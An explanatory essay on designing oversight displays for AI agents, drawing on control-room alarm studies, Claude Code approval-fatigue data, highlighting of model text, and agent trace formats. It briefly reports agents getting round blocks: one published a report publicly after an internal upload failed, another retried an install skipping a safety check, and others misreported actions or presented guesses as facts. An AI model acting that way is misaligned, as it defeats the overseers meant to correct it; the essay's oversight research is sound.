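A plant could meet all these targets and still have an important alarm that nobody understands. Hunter and colleagues therefore developed a separate check for critical alarms. A reviewer spends around 15 minutes per alarm going through 35 statements about whether the operator can notice the alarm, keep track of it as others arrive, diagnose the cause, plan a response and carry it out. A team overseeing AI agents could check its few most serious alerts in a similar way.

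### Testing the rate limits

The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on experts' estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested how many alarms people could handle.

Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, had 39 volunteers run a simulated oil pipeline with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Response times were about the same up to ten alarms but significantly longer at 20. At 20 alarms, people responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. They did this partly by neglecting low-priority alarms, according to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two of the researchers. A 2015 journal version of the study, under the same title, recommends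 at most one alarm a minute.

*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 professional operators for an hour at a time, with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At that speed, 30 alarms would take about 13 minutes to handle, but they arrived every ten minutes, so a queue built up. Grouping alarms by priority made no significant difference this time, perhaps because only 5% of the alarms were high priority, compared with a third in the student experiment.

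These results suggest that the official targets are cautious for people who have nothing else to do. They also show that the manageable rate depends on how long each alarm takes. An overseer could handle far fewer agent alerts that take ten minutes each to check than 26-second pipeline alarms. If one overseer received the 109 daily alerts from the earlier agent example over an eight-hour shift, the rate would be about 2.3 every ten minutes, which is in the poor range of the targets above.

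### Screens that help during a flood

During an alarm flood, a list sorted by time scrolls faster than anyone can read it, and important alarms disappear off the page. People also tend to deal with one fault at a time. Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people working on one fault took no action on another. A display therefore has to keep showing that other problems need attention.

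#### A fixed overview

One remedy is to give each important alarm a permanent place on the screen, like the labelled warning lights on an old control panel. Operators then know where to look, and the pattern of lights shows which part of the plant has a problem.

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) reports the most realistic test. Six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each handled 16 incidents in a full control-room simulator. They used fixed alarm tiles, tiles combined with a message list, or alarms built into the diagrams of the plant. The crews strongly favoured alarms in fixed positions, although new alarms became hard to spot when many tiles were lit. However, the type of display had little effect on how well they controlled the plant or understood what was happening.

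The researchers concluded that all the alarm systems were well designed and that the operators adapted by getting information elsewhere on the screens. The study had only six crews, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit. An earlier simulation for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators did worse with an extra top-level safety display than with the control panel alone. Its researchers urged caution because that panel was already a kind of safety display. Even so, an overview that duplicates other screens may give people more to look at without helping them.

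#### Colour and grouping

Many control-room designers use grey or muted colours for normal equipment and keep strong colours for alarms. This rule fits the finding that people easily spot a red item among grey ones, but its use in control rooms rests largely on expert judgement. Buddaraju cites a study in which operators dealt with events in 41% less time after their interface was redesigned. That result is for the whole interface, so it doesn't show how much the colours contributed.

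Designers also try to group alarms that share a cause. An experiment with 45 working operators at a South African fuel company tested a related idea, grouping alarms by equipment area. *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, published in Chemical Processing, describes six simulated alarm floods that averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes. Operators used a traditional list or one of two displays that also showed recent alarms for each area, and had to say where the problem was and what was wrong.

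Operators did better when they picked one area, looked at its alarms together and acknowledged them as a group. They could do this with all three displays, but it helped more with the display that arranged each area's alarms along a timeline than with the traditional list. Many went back to their habit of reading a single long list, even though the researchers had trained them not to. Some thought they were doing better that way because they noticed fewer alarms. This false confidence suggests that training should include feedback on what people missed.

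#### Hiding consequences

When a pump stops, the flow falls, a tank runs low and other equipment shuts down. Each of these events can set off an alarm. Software can show the alarm for the pump and suppress the alarms for the expected consequences.

In the nuclear experiment, removing nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about 50%, and removing redundant ones as well brought the reduction to about 75%. Operators preferred the largest reduction and did not identify any important information it had removed, but their performance barely changed.

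Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reports a more extreme reduction. Eleven operators at a Canadian chemical plant handled a simulated compressor failure with either about 250 alarms or about five. They had to discover that a valve shown as closed on the display was still open. With fewer alarms, they reported a substantially lower workload. But the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before they found the faulty valve, which suggests that fewer alarms did not help them find it much sooner. The operators knew in advance that a valve would fail, which probably made them look for it.

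Automating the operator's response did help. When software cut it from about 120 actions to eight, the plant burned off significantly less gas. Overseers of AI agents might similarly gain more from software that safely pauses a failing agent than from a shorter list of alerts.

Suppressing alarms is also risky because designers cannot foresee every incident in which a hidden alarm might matter. The nuclear operators wanted suppressed alarms to remain available on a separate screen rather than in a permanent second list of low-priority alarms, which they found distracting.

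### Approval fatigue

People who use AI agents can face a similar overload when an agent asks for permission before each risky step. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, originally asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97% and that developers had to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 100 a day, a request arrives about every five minutes of an eight-hour shift.

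Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people rejected.

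Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Mistakes in the test environment also could not damage anything the testers owned, so people may be more careful with their real projects.

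Users also find ways to avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about 48% of active command-line users had set rules that allowed all or nearly all commands. Process plants have the same problem. The Energy Institute quotes a standard safety textbook's warning that operators may disregard alarms or even disable the devices that produce them. A permanent "don't ask again" rule resembles a shelved alarm that never comes back, so a time limit would make it safer.

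Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of these rejections may have been about the plan's quality rather than safety. Still, people seem more willing to think about one meaningful decision than about dozens of small ones.

Anthropic's solution was to have software check the actions. Harmless tools and most edits inside a project go ahead automatically. A classifier checks the remaining actions in two stages, first with a quick, cautious filter, then with a slower review of anything the filter flags. The second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases.

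Most refusals never reach a person, because the agent receives them and tries a safer approach. The software prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

### Taking one agent alert through the review

Suppose a company's monitor produces 60 alerts a day labelled "unusual tool use". In its current form, the alert fails the review. It has many possible causes, its consequences are unclear, and the only response is to have a look. The team reads a day's worth of alerts and divides them by what the agent did:

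| What the agent did | Alerts a day | If nobody acts | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched or read far more files than usual | 38 | Higher costs | Software stops the run when it reaches its budget | Log entry |
| Used a new tool to edit files inside its project | 15 | Changes that are easy to undo | None | Nothing |
| Tried to delete or upload data without a clear request | 5 | Permanent loss or a leak within seconds | Software blocks the action and the agent tries another way | Log entry, with an alarm after three blocks in a row |
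| Looked for other passwords after a login failed | 2 | Access to systems outside its task | Software blocks further searches, and a person checks what the agent read and replaces exposed passwords | Alarm |

Reading many files might be the first step in copying a database. But the worst harm occurs when the data leave the company, and the third rule covers uploads. Edits inside a project need no separate log entry because the agent's trace already records them.

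In the third case, an alarm would come too late unless software blocked the action first. In the fourth, a person still has useful work to do after the block, because the agent may already have read a password that someone has to identify and replace.

The overseer now receives about two alarms a day, plus the occasional repeated block, instead of 60 alerts. The new label could be "Agent searched for passwords outside its task", followed by the required response. The team would then set the alarm's priority by comparing it with the company's other alarms.

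The new rules are also narrower. "Unusual tool use" was vague, but it could catch behaviour that nobody had thought of, so the team should keep the old score in the background and regularly review a sample of the highest-scoring runs.

### Differences between plants and agents

A plant is partly predictable because physical laws limit what can go wrong. Engineers know how much liquid a tank holds and how fast it fills, so they can calculate how long the operator has before it overflows. They can't calculate this from an AI agent's anomaly score of 0.9, because the agent might cause harm in the next second, next week or never.

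Plant accidents also surprise people, so the contrast should not be exaggerated. Stanton quotes the psychologist James Reason, who called each incident "a truly novel event" in which past experience is of little help. Control-room rules were developed with such surprises in mind, and these surprises are one reason operators want access to suppressed alarms.

Agents differ more clearly from equipment such as pipes in that they may look for another route when blocked. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from installing software, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

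This makes it riskier to hide the consequences of a known fault. If a shared password expires and 50 agents report failed logins, it makes sense to combine the reports into one alarm. But one of those agents might respond by searching for somebody else's password, so the display should group only the identical login errors and still show anything else those agents do. Rules based on boundaries, such as data leaving the company, will probably be more reliable than rules based on particular ways of failing, because they still apply when an agent crosses the boundary in a new way.

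A fixed overview also needs some adaptation, because agents may start and finish within minutes, whereas a plant's pumps stay in the same place for years. The designer could instead give permanent positions to the things that need protection, such as customer records, the live website and outgoing network connections, and show which agents are using each one. No experiment described here tested such a display.

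Alarm reviews will also go out of date faster for AI systems than for plants. A plant repeats its review when its equipment changes, but a company may replace the model behind its agents several times a year. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing proposed alarm changes against the past month's or year's alarms. An AI team can do the same with its stored records, counting the alerts the new rules would have removed and checking whether any known incident would have gone unnoticed. Old records cannot contain failures that only the new model produces, so the team should review a larger sample of unflagged runs in the first weeks after each model change.

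## Colouring and highlighting model text

An overseer who opens an alert often has to read what the model wrote, which may run to several pages. Colour can direct attention to the parts that most need checking. Some displays colour each token (a word or piece of a word), while others highlight longer spans, such as a phrase or a claim. Readers will probably spend most of their time on the coloured parts, so the rule for what gets coloured partly determines which errors they find.

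### From a token to a colour

The colour of a token usually comes from its probability or from a probe score. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then selecting one, and software can record the probability of the selected token. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into colours as follows:

1. The software took the logarithm of each token's probability and dropped punctuation.
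2. If a word consisted of several tokens, the software averaged their logarithms.
3. It converted the average back into a probability and subtracted this from 1, which gave an uncertainty score between 0 and 1.
4. It coloured the background of each word, using darker red for higher scores.
5. Readers could set a threshold, and only words above it stayed highlighted.

For a word made of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is:

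1 − exp((ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.10, 0.99 and 0.99. The formula gives a score of 0.54. The first piece had only a 10% chance, but the later pieces were almost inevitable and pull the score down. Scoring the word by its least likely piece would give 0.90. With a threshold of 0.6, only this second rule would highlight the word.

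Text can also be coloured by probe score. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) scored each token by multiplying its activations by the numbers that define the probe's direction and adding up the results. In their published example, red tokens scored as more deceptive and blue ones as more honest. A later section discusses whether a probe deserves such a label. The scores can be any positive or negative number, so the designer also has to decide which score gets the darkest red. Bajwa and Poesio warn that no threshold is comparable between types of probe, or between text like the training examples and unfamiliar text.

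### Uncertain wording and factual errors

A low token probability shows the model could easily have written something else at that point, but the alternatives may mean the same thing. If "began" and "started" each have a probability of 0.45 after "The meeting", either word gets an uncertainty score of 0.55, although no fact is in doubt. A false date the model produces almost every time gets a score near zero.

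*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score because other words could have followed "Polish". The mistake is the year, which should be 1903.

They also tested token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Across five language models, a claim that the model tended to contradict in its other answers had higher token entropy than a consistent claim only 57–60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Independent annotators checked 2,000 claims from one of the models against outside sources and found 18.6% wrong. Removing the 20% of claims with the highest token entropy reduced the error rate among the rest only to 15.2%.

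The same problem affects computer code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues highlighted low-probability tokens in three short programs written by an AI model. The highlights often fell on the start of a new section of code, comparison operators and new variable names. In one program, a programmer only had to delete an unnecessary "0" to pass the tests, but the highlights appeared on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

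### The scaling trap

Probe scores often differ by small amounts, so a designer may stretch the colours to fit each passage. A common method is to standardise the scores, which means subtracting the passage's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a probe scores three words in each of two passages:

| Passage | Raw scores | Standardised within the passage | Standardised against ordinary text |
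|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 |
| Suspicious | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 9, 17 |

Standardising within each passage makes the two sets of scores identical, so the harmless passage gets the same deep red as the suspicious one. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average is even worse, because the harmless passage then scores higher (1, 2 and 3) than the suspicious one (0.25, 1.25 and 2.25). The last column avoids the problem by using the average and standard deviation of a large sample of ordinary text, here both 0.05.

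Bajwa and Poesio published a deception heat map that shows the same text twice, once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one. Any difference in colour comes from the context. A reader can see which words stand out in each version. But the map scales its values by their spread within the scored text, so the colours are a poor guide to how much higher one version scored overall, which is what an overseer would want to know.

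A second heat map in the same paper shows attention weights, which are each token's share of a probe's overall score for a reply. The weights in a reply always add up to 1, so even a harmless reply has a darkest token, which an overseer could easily mistake for a suspicious one. Bajwa and Poesio print the largest raw weight above the map, and a similar label on a deception map would help readers notice when the strongest red stands for a score of only 0.03.

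Scaling within a passage is reasonable for a reviewer who already knows the passage is bad and wants to find the worst part. Live monitoring needs a fixed scale, for the same reason that charts of different agents do. One option is to colour only tokens that score higher than 99% of tokens in ordinary text. A harmless page of 500 tokens will still have about five coloured ones, so a few coloured tokens should not count as an alert. The team also has to recalculate the scale when it replaces the model or monitors a new kind of work.

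### Colouring words, reasoning steps or whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how the level of detail affects people who use an AI system's answers. They recruited 275 people online and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. The remaining 192 had no medical occupation, and each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using answers that a language model had written in advance. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

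The experimenters randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One showed the answer without any uncertainty, and another coloured its words as described above. A third presented the reasoning as a diagram of linked boxes, with a central claim, arguments for and against it, and an uncertainty score for each. The last showed one score for the whole answer as a bar. The average results, with confidence rated from 1 to 5, were:

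| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer | Confidence in the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 3.58 | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 3.62 | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 3.44 | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 3.50 | 61.7% |

Colouring the words made people agree with the AI significantly more often. The odds of agreement were 1.62 times as high as with no uncertainty display, after allowing for differences between people and questions. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement.

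Colouring words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them more accurate, because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Agreement rose from about 82% to 88% when the AI was right, and from about 50% to 58% when it was wrong. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.9 without colour and 1.0 with it. People were therefore about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones but more inclined to accept both, which is a bad result for an overseer, whose job is to catch the wrong ones.

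People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74% compared with 68%), but their confidence in their own answers was 0.40 standard deviations lower. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself and used it in place of outside sources. The single score for the whole answer also lowered confidence, by 0.23 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how often people checked.

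Accuracy, time taken and confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the four groups. Some participants described the coloured words as an "attention guide" and others as "visual noise".

The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities and appeared as a heat map, while the other scores were the model's own estimates and appeared as a diagram or a bar. The researchers argue that each level of detail calls for its own method. But people may have checked less with the diagram because a list of arguments for and against looked thorough, regardless of its scores. To separate these effects, an experimenter could show one kind of score in one visual style at all three levels. The increase in agreement also needs to be replicated, since it only just reached statistical significance in a study that measured many outcomes.

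### When highlighting helps

Highlighting helped people choose correctly despite a model's errors in a study of online shopping research. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to use a search tool based on a language model to compare pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. For some participants, the tool highlighted measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the remaining measurements in green. On a question where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people without highlights chose the right car, compared with 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green.

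The highlights helped because they led people to query the tool again. Among those who started by asking the tool for the full comparison, 15 of 31 people with highlights made a useful follow-up query on the hard question, compared with 5 of 24 on an easier one. Without highlights, only two of 19 did so on either question.

This study differed from the medical one in several ways that favoured highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues marked only measurements, which have less room for harmless variation than ordinary wording, so a low probability more often means that the value is in doubt. They also arranged for the errors to carry low probabilities, and gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first on the hard question. A second query was therefore a quick check that usually returned the right answer. The result shows how much highlights can help when they are accurate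 and easy to act on, but not how often real displays will meet those conditions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate highlights. Thirty programmers corrected AI-written code with no highlights, with highlights on low-probability tokens, or with highlights on the tokens that other programmers were most likely to change. Both kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of text. Tasks took an average of 9.3 minutes with no highlights, 9.6 with low-probability tokens highlighted and 8.6 with predicted edits highlighted. Only the difference in time between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. The finished code passed 38%, 30% and 50% of tests respectively, but these differences could be due to chance.

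The predicted edits came from six programmers who had already corrected the same code. An overseer's display would not have that advantage. Even so, participants rated these highlights only 3.9 out of 7 for usefulness. Some complained that they could not tell from a highlight whether to delete something, add something or change the whole line.

A highlight is least useful to someone who cannot judge the marked text. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people who spoke only the original language decided whether a Spanish translation was safe to share. Highlighting errors did not significantly improve their decisions, but the three other aids did: an AI explanation of the translation's quality, a translation back into their own language, and a table of questions and answers about the content, which worked best.

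An overseer may be in the same position when a display highlights a line of unfamiliar code. Placing evidence beside the highlight, such as the source document a claim cites or the log entry for an action, would probably help more than a stronger colour. More colours may not help either. In pilot tests, Spatharioti and colleagues found that schemes with more than two colours were less effective than those with one or two, which is a reason for caution about the proposal to show one probe as hue and another as saturation.

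### Highlighting whole claims

Many of the problems with coloured words arise because a reader can rarely check a single word. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a probe that finds the claims in a text and gives each an uncertainty score. To create training examples, they had a model answer a question once and then 20 more times with more randomness. A second model split the original answer into claims and compared each claim with the 20 other answers. The target score is the number of answers that contradict the claim divided by the number that support or contradict it. If 12 answers support a claim, four contradict it and four do not mention it, the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

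The probe learns to predict these scores from the model's activations, so in use it needs only one answer. It gave a higher score to a claim that the model tended to contradict than to a consistent one 91–94% of the time, far more often than token entropy did. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of claims reduced the share that annotators judged wrong from 18.6% to 10.5%.

Finding the exact boundaries of an error is still difficult. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a language model instructed to find unsupported statements in text. Its highlights overlapped 74.9% of 10,066 errors marked by people. Highlights that were too long exceeded the marked error by an average of 23 words, and those that were too short fell short by 31. A reader who checks only the highlighted words could miss the part that is wrong.

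The 74.9% may understate the detector's performance. Another model examined the errors that no highlight overlapped and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. That leaves roughly 900 real errors that the detector missed.

Both studies evaluated the highlights themselves, not whether readers make better decisions with them, and the medical experiment shows that they might not.

### When unmarked text looks checked

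Zhang and colleagues warn that a reader who sees a few highlighted claims may assume that the rest have been checked. The chemical-plant experiments showed that people interpret an alarm system's silence in the same way.

There is less direct evidence for this effect with text. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens alone when the display highlighted predicted edits, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when it had no highlights. These figures are not directly comparable because the first excludes the highlighted tokens, which most needed changing. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that, without highlights, programmers also left alone about 87% of the tokens that the display would have left unmarked. Almost the whole difference may therefore come from which tokens were counted, rather than from overreliance.

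Another result from that study is more worrying, although it involves very few people. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the program pass every test, but it still failed in one case the tests did not cover. About the same number of people made this mistake with each display. Those who saw the accurate highlight submitted their faulty code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those with no highlights.

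The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats with confidence. If all 20 extra answers contain the same false claim, none contradicts it, and its uncertainty score is zero. The human annotations collected by Zhang and colleagues show how common such errors are. Suppose a display highlighted every claim with a target score of at least 0.5:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | about 226 | about 65 | 291 |
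| Not highlighted | about 147 | about 1,562 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 373 | about 1,627 | 2,000 |

This highlighter misses 39% of the errors, so an overseer who read only the highlights would find at most 226 of the 373. It still looks good by the usual measures, because about 78% of its highlights are real errors and it marks only 4% of correct claims.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of these errors but also cause more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.3 for medical or legal review and 0.7 for creative writing. No threshold can catch a false claim with a score of zero, so finding one requires a different kind of check, such as comparing the claim with a source or a log.

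A display can at least avoid suggesting that unmarked text is safe. Green is a risky colour for low uncertainty because many people will read it as "correct". Green did no visible harm in the car study, but the experimenters had made the errors appear in red, so the study did not test what happens when a green number is wrong. A designer could reserve green for claims that software has checked against a source, and show a count such as "3 of 14 claims checked against sources" above the text.

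Overseers can also check a few unmarked claims at random. With 8.6% of the unmarked claims wrong, they would find about one error in every twelve claims checked, a far higher rate than from checking unflagged runs in the agent example. Regular checks would show overseers how far they can trust the unmarked text and let the team estimate how many errors its highlighter misses.

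## Presenting what an agent did

An AI agent can reach the right result by the wrong method, so an overseer who checks only the final answer may miss a serious fault. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the laboratory's tolerance. With different flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong number. The researchers discovered it only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

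Reviewing the steps takes time, though. Passi and Singh also describe a run in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. A designer who shortens such a log may leave out the part that contains the fault.

### Five formats for a trace

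Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several formats with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Designers have five main choices:

- Full log. The display lists every action with a description and often a screenshot.
- Summary. A few sentences give the result and outline how the agent got it.
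- Flowchart. Boxes show the main actions and arrows show their order. Clicking on a box opens the matching screenshot.
- Cited answer. The answer comes with a short justification, and clicking on an underlined phrase opens the evidence for it.
- Checklist. One list gives the requirements, which are the things that must be true for the answer to be correct. Another gives the assumptions, which are choices the agent made that the user had not specified. Each item links to its evidence.

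Software can list the requirements before the agent starts. For example, if the user wants the price of a train ticket for Friday, the agent must search for Friday's trains. Assumptions are harder to list in advance because many arise only when the agent runs into something unexpected.

### A guessed ticket price

One task in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why an agent's assumptions matter. The agent had to work out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits in a year. Of the twelve attempts that ran to completion, ten gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

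Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the two-year-old gets in free, the family's passes cost $250, and the agent guesses $25 for the five-year-old. (These prices are invented.) Four visits would then cost 4 × (2 × 40 + 25) = $420, a saving of $170 with the passes. If a child's ticket really costs $32, the saving is $198. Every dollar of error in the guess changes the answer by four dollars. Here is how the guess might appear in each format:

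| Format | What the reader sees | Is the guess visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | "Child price not found, using $25", among dozens of other steps | Only to someone who reads that step |
| Summary | "Tickets would cost $420 and passes $250, so you save $170" | No |
| Flowchart | Find ticket prices → find pass prices → calculate saving | No |
| Cited answer | The same sentence as the summary, with a link from "$420" to the ticket page | Only to someone who opens the page and notices that it has no child price |
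| Checklist | "Child price: not found. Assumption: a child's ticket costs $25 (estimate, no source)" | Yes |

The summary's arithmetic is correct and it omits the guessed figure, so the reader has little reason to ask where the total came from. The flowchart is worse in one respect, because its first box suggests that the agent found all the prices.

An assumptions list is also useful when a question has no single right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third only weekend prices. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, which also affected the price. A list would let participants choose the assumptions they wanted without reading the log.

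The researchers ran the aquarium task only with Magentic-UI's original log, so they did not measure whether an assumptions line would help people notice the guess. An agent that treats its own estimate as a fact will also not report it as an assumption. Ordinary software could catch some of these cases by searching the pages the agent opened for each number used in the final calculation and listing any it cannot find.

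### Three studies of people checking an agent

Each of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. In the first study, participants missed small but important errors in the full log, which they found long and repetitive. When an agent had to order a pizza, one participant believed a log entry saying it had put three items in the cart, although the cart contained only two. An agent's description of an action is weaker evidence than the state of the website afterwards, so a display should show the cart itself.

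The second study compared flowcharts, cited answers and checklists. Participants imagined returning to find that the agent had finished a task they had given it, and had to decide whether its answer was correct. They used each format for three tasks, two of which the agent had answered incorrectly, and could always open the full log.

| | Flowchart | Cited answer | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
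| Judged correctly when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist looks best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 59% for flowcharts and from 45% to 81% for checklists. Each format had its own tasks, so the checklist's may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer with the checklist, and the extra time alone could have helped. They went back to the full log eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited answer. Some found the checklist hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order of events.

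For the third study, the researchers combined the formats. They put a checklist next to the full log, linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots, and added a short cited summary. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the plain log. Half of the answers were wrong.

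#### Same errors missed, with more confidence

Accuracy rose only from 73% with the plain log (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% with the combined display (37 of 48). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from right answers, which they rejected twice with the plain log and never with the combined display. People who caught an error took less time with the combined display, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271.

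The change in confidence is more worrying. Participants rated how sure they were from 1 to 7 after each judgement. These are the averages for the answers they accepted:

| | Plain log | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the plain log, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a team could have used that doubt to decide which answers to recheck. With the combined display, the difference in confidence disappeared.

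All of these results are uncertain. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the display could have done moderate harm or a lot of good. The effect on confidence in missed errors was 0.85 standard deviations (0.01 to 1.88), so it could be almost zero or very large. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. This may have made the two displays look more alike than they would in everyday use, where several participants said they would put in less effort.

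### Reasonable plans and green check marks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest two reasons why people confidently accept wrong answers. The first is that the agent's process looks reasonable, which was the most common explanation people gave in the second study for accepting a wrong answer. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", so the answer was believable. But an agent can fail to carry out a step of a sensible plan. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but hides the details of each step, which may be why people did worst with it.

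People can make a similar mistake with a checklist. A participant in the third study decided an answer was right because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But a requirement like "The ticket must be for Friday" can make sense even if the agent never looked at Friday's tickets.

The other suggested cause is the green check marks. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's account, even where it was wrong. If the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark, which a reader could easily take to mean that someone had verified the work. One participant complained that the mark made the system look 100% confident. The researchers did not test the same checklist without the marks, so the effect of the marks remains a guess.

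As with highlighted text, green is best kept for requirements that software has confirmed independently, such as whether a file exists or how many items are in a cart. Other requirements could have a grey "agent reports done" label. Separating "not found" from "contradicted" also helps, because an agent that could not find a child's ticket price needs a different response from one that used the wrong price.

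#### Noticing what is missing

Missing steps are particularly hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI model's reasoning about whether a situation shown in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

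| Explanation | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 16% |
| Missing step | 39% |
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |

Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.7 for missing steps and about 1.5 for contradictions. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error than neutral wording did, but it didn't significantly change how much they said they trusted the system.

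An overseer can often check an agent's steps against a log, unlike a moral judgement. But the fruit-fly shortcut was also a missing step, and the laboratory's automatic check did not catch it. A list of requirements drawn up before the run could make such gaps easier to see. If the list includes "calculate an average for each fly" and the agent never does so, the display would show that item with no evidence beside it, whereas a record of completed actions would not show the omission.

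### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

A check mark is a simple form of verdict. The best comparison of verdicts and evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It searched the web, quoted useful passages, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

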